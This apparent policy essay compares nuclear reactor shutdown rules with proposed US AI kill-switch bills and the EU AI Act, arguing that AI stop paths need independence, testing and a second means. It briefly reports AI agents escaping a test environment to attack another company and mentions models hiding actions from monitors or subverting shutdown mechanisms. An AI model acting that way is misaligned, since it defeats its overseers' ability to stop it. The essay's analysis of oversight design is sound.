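US reactor owners must keep a working scram system as a condition of their licences. No federal law puts a comparable duty on AI companies, although several bills in Congress would let officials order a stop. The reactor rules mainly cover how to build the shutdown path, since instruments usually trigger a scram. The AI bills cover who may order a stop in much more detail than the equipment that would carry it out.

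### Design criteria for reactors

The basic rules are the general design criteria in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, the part of the federal code on reactor licences. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted them in 1971. President Trump told the NRC in 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale, so future reactors may face different wording.

Under Criterion 23, the protection system must fail into a safe state, or one that its designers have shown to be acceptable on some other basis, if it is disconnected, loses its power or air supply, or is exposed to fire, steam or similar conditions. The criterion doesn't mention de-energise-to-trip, but that is the simplest way for a scram to comply. The second permitted state allows for equipment such as emergency pumps, which need power to start.

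Criterion 24 separates a reactor's protection system from its control system. They may share parts, such as a sensor, but if a shared part or any part of the control system fails, what remains must still meet every requirement for a protection system. Lochbaum traces the concern to a 1958 accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho, caused by the failure of a shared instrument system. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the regulators, pressed for separation when he reviewed licence applications in 1966 and 1967.

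In a training cluster, the scheduler and the training software are the control system. Criterion 24's standard would allow a stop circuit to take readings from them but require it to work without them. OpenAI's Control Room would probably not meet that standard, because it relies on the inference engine to refuse requests.

Under Criterion 21, no single failure may disable the protection system, and staff must be able to test it one channel at a time while the reactor runs. Each plant's licence sets the test intervals.

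Criterion 26 requires two independent systems of different design for controlling the chain reaction. One must use control rods, with a margin for stuck ones. In a pressurised-water reactor, the other is boron dissolved in the cooling water. The second system only has to be fast enough for planned changes in power, so a plant could meet the criterion without a second way to stop quickly, which was the issue in the 1970s argument over failed scrams.

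### The rule on failed scrams

The NRC proposed a rule on failed scrams in November 1981 and adopted it in June 1984, after Salem. The rule, 10 CFR 50.62, requires different equipment for different reactors:

- Every pressurised-water reactor needs a separate system that starts the backup feedwater and shuts down the turbine if a scram appears to have failed.
- Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second scram system, different in kind from the first and independent of it from the sensors' output to the point where it cuts the power to the rods.
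- Boiling-water reactors need a second set of valves to release the air that holds back the rods, an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a system of specified capacity for injecting boron.

Westinghouse reactors are exempt from the requirement for a second scram system, largely because of cost. The exemption covers Salem, a Westinghouse plant whose failure helped bring about the rule.

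The new scram equipment still acts through the original rods. At Browns Ferry, the water above the pistons had nowhere to go, so a second set of air valves would not have helped and only the boron would have worked.

An NRC review in 2003 concluded that the rule had reduced risk at a reasonable cost. Lochbaum disagrees. He attributes the fall in scrams, from eight per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by 1992, to owners fixing ordinary faults. He also believes that the NRC's bulletins after Browns Ferry and Salem did more than the rule to make scrams reliable. He may well be right, but those bulletins were also government demands, so they would be evidence for quick, specific orders after an accident rather than for leaving the matter to the owners.

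### Faults that copies of a program share

Four sensor channels give little protection if all four run the same faulty program. In 1993, as plants began to replace relays with computers, the NRC set a policy on such shared faults. An applicant has to assume that a shared software fault disables the protection system, then work out what would happen in each accident covered by the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could defeat a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function, one the same fault is unlikely to affect. The control room must also have manual controls independent of the safety computers.

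The policy allows the backup to be ordinary equipment of good quality, and to perform a different function if that also keeps the plant safe. In 2023 the commissioners also let applicants use risk calculations to justify having no automatic backup of a different kind.

A cluster operator could use the 1993 method without buying anything. The operator would assume that one firmware bug makes every server ignore the stop command, then list what would still end the run. If nothing on the list works independently of the firmware, the stop path has a serious gap.

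### Two bills introduced on the same day

Two bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, each with sponsors from both parties. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) deals only with shutdown. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is a much broader bill on the most capable models, and its section 8 covers emergency orders.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
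|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a "covered incident" | When a catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Companies covered | Those that offer a large model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations |
| Training | Not named | Covered, as "development" |
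| Capability to keep ready | Stop inference, cut off users, shut down | None in section 8 |
| Check that the stop happened | Government audit or inspection | None in section 8 |
| End of the order | No date or criteria | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

The Kill Switch Act would be a weak tool for stopping a training run. It requires companies to be able to "shut down" a model but doesn't define the phrase, and the other actions it lists all concern a model in use. Like Control Room, an order to stop inference would interrupt reinforcement learning but not pre-training. The bill would not cover a company that trained a very capable model and sold nothing.

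The FRONTIER Act clearly covers training, and it handles saved checkpoints well. Unless the order says otherwise, a suspension also applies to any modified version of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs or weights, so a company couldn't lawfully resume the run under another name. But the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it.

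The two bills also differ on whether harm has to come first. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". The definition of an incident is fairly broad, though. It includes a model hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, even if nobody is hurt.

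Incidents during "structured testing" don't count. That exception makes sense for a laboratory exercise, but it is harder to apply to a case like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The better reading is that an attack on another company is no longer part of the test, though a lawyer could argue the opposite while the agents were still running.

Neither bill could stop a training run quickly by itself. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident under the Kill Switch Act and normally 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Officials could learn of an incident sooner, but they would still have to consult each other, make a determination and send an order. In a reactor, criterion 20 requires the protection system to start a shutdown automatically. A government order is more useful for keeping a run stopped, or for overruling a company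 that refuses to stop it, than for stopping an incident as it happens.

An order under section 8 takes effect when officials serve it on the company and must include a timeline for compliance. If the company's stop path then failed, the company would be breaking the law, but the model would still be running. The Kill Switch Act's biggest advantage is its duty to have a stop ready. But the bill wouldn't treat a "technical defect" as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it, and it wouldn't require the company to pause its models in the meantime.

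### When an order ends

An order under the Kill Switch Act resembles a latched stop with no reset procedure. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails and the order stands. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Meanwhile, it has to keep the model's weights and records, which preserves the evidence but also everything needed to restart.

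The FRONTIER Act has a much more careful procedure. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order without a full finding of risk. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and must lift an order once the company meets its conditions or the danger has passed.

These deadlines leave a small gap, because a late decision could end the stop whether or not the model had become safer. If a company requests its hearing on day 10, the decision is due on day 40 and the provisional order lapses on day 45. If the decision came more than five days late, the order would already have lapsed and no final order could follow. The Secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

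Orders should expire because an indefinite suspension could ruin a company on thin evidence. But an order that lapses unless an official acts in time works in the opposite way to a latched stop, which holds until someone resets it. A safer version would extend the provisional order automatically until the hearing decision, with a short limit on the extension.

The bills also conflict, though a one-line amendment would fix this. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could argue that a shutdown order from the Secretary of Homeland Security was unenforceable in the cases where the danger was greatest.

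### The bills in December 2026

Neither the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) nor the *FRONTIER Act* is law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists the original version of that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take it up in September and add requirements for containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Senator John Kennedy also planned a kill switch bill, but it had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

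Attention has since moved to three newer texts, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the original's Republican lead sponsor, has not formally joined the revised version. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have overridden many of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, by which point most of the training is done.

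The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest on training. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Officials could therefore order stops long before anyone had checked that companies could carry them out.

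Separately, the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those auditors could ask for records of stop tests without waiting for a new law.

### The stop button in European law

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for AI that controls machinery, because an abrupt stop could hurt someone.

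These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council negotiated a postponement this year that moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does little to help stop a training run. The Act generally excludes research and development before a system goes on the market. It also lets the provider build the oversight measures into the AI system, so a stop button that depends on the software it is meant to stop could comply.

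### Independence, testing and a second means

| | Independent of what it stops? | Periodic testing? | Second means of a different kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor design criteria | Yes | Yes, while the reactor runs | Yes, but it may be slow |
| Rule on failed scrams | Yes, and of the first trip system | Must be "reliable"; no interval given | Yes, depending on the reactor |
| NRC software policy | Manual controls must be | Not covered | Usually |
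| AI Kill Switch Act | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The gap is oddest in the Kill Switch Act, which lists "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism" among the things a model might do but doesn't require the mechanism to be out of the model's reach. The Secretary could add that requirement to the detailed rules, or put it in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill calls for within 180 days.

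The audits in that bill come after an order, so the first full test of a company's stop path might be a real emergency. Suppose, as with the power-off button, that a hidden fault disables the path once in 20 years on average. If nobody tests it for three years, the chance that it is broken when the order arrives is

1 − e^(−3/20) ≈ 0.14, or 14%

With yearly tests it would average about 2.5%.

### A time limit or a specified design

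Congress could require a shutdown path to be independent and tested, with a second way to stop the run. Or it could set only a result, such as "every accelerator in the run must stop within 60 seconds of an order", and let companies decide how to meet it.

A time limit has advantages because it lets companies choose how to meet it. Training clusters change much faster than reactors, and a rule written for one building with a central UPS would poorly suit a run spread over four sites. Companies also know their own systems better than officials do, and one might choose breakers while another chooses expiring chip licences. The NRC's 2023 decision to relax its software policy suggests that even an experienced regulator can find a fixed diversity requirement too rigid. Extra stop equipment also causes more false trips, and a company would rather weigh that drawback itself.

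Reactor regulators tried a kind of outcome standard, but nobody could measure whether plants met it. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission set a goal of less than a one-in-10-million chance per reactor per year of an accident in which a scram failed and people outside the plant suffered serious consequences. Lochbaum recounts that some experts put the true chance for existing plants as high as one in 1,000, while others thought the plants already met the goal. By the rule of three, showing from experience that they met it would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 300,000 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. In 1978 the NRC loosened the goal to one in a million, but the argument continued much as before.

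A stopping time is easier to measure than a tiny probability because it takes only one drill. But to claim with 95% confidence that the stop meets the limit at least 99% of the time, a company would need about 300 successful drills in a row, or nearly six years of weekly tests. Drills on a healthy cluster would also be weak evidence that the stop works during an attack. A rule requiring the stop to be independent of the cluster's software addresses that case directly, and an inspector could check compliance from the wiring and the network plan.

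Whether a stop meets a time limit also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI's stop on 20 September might have met a limit measured from the manual command, but it would clearly have failed one measured from the alert. "Stopped" needs a definition too, because a gate that blocks a model's output can meet a 60-second limit while the accelerators keep computing.

A rule can prescribe a design without naming the parts. Most of 10 CFR 50.62 specifies what a second system must do and what it must not share with the first, and leaves the choice of equipment to the owner. An AI law could do the same by setting a time limit, requiring that the stop not rely on software the model can reach, and making companies report their test results. Cost weakens the case for also requiring a second way to stop a run, as the exemption for Westinghouse reactors shows, but the case is stronger where the first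 way is software. A company whose only stop is a program would have to show that one bug couldn't disable it everywhere, and installing a breaker may cost less than proving that.
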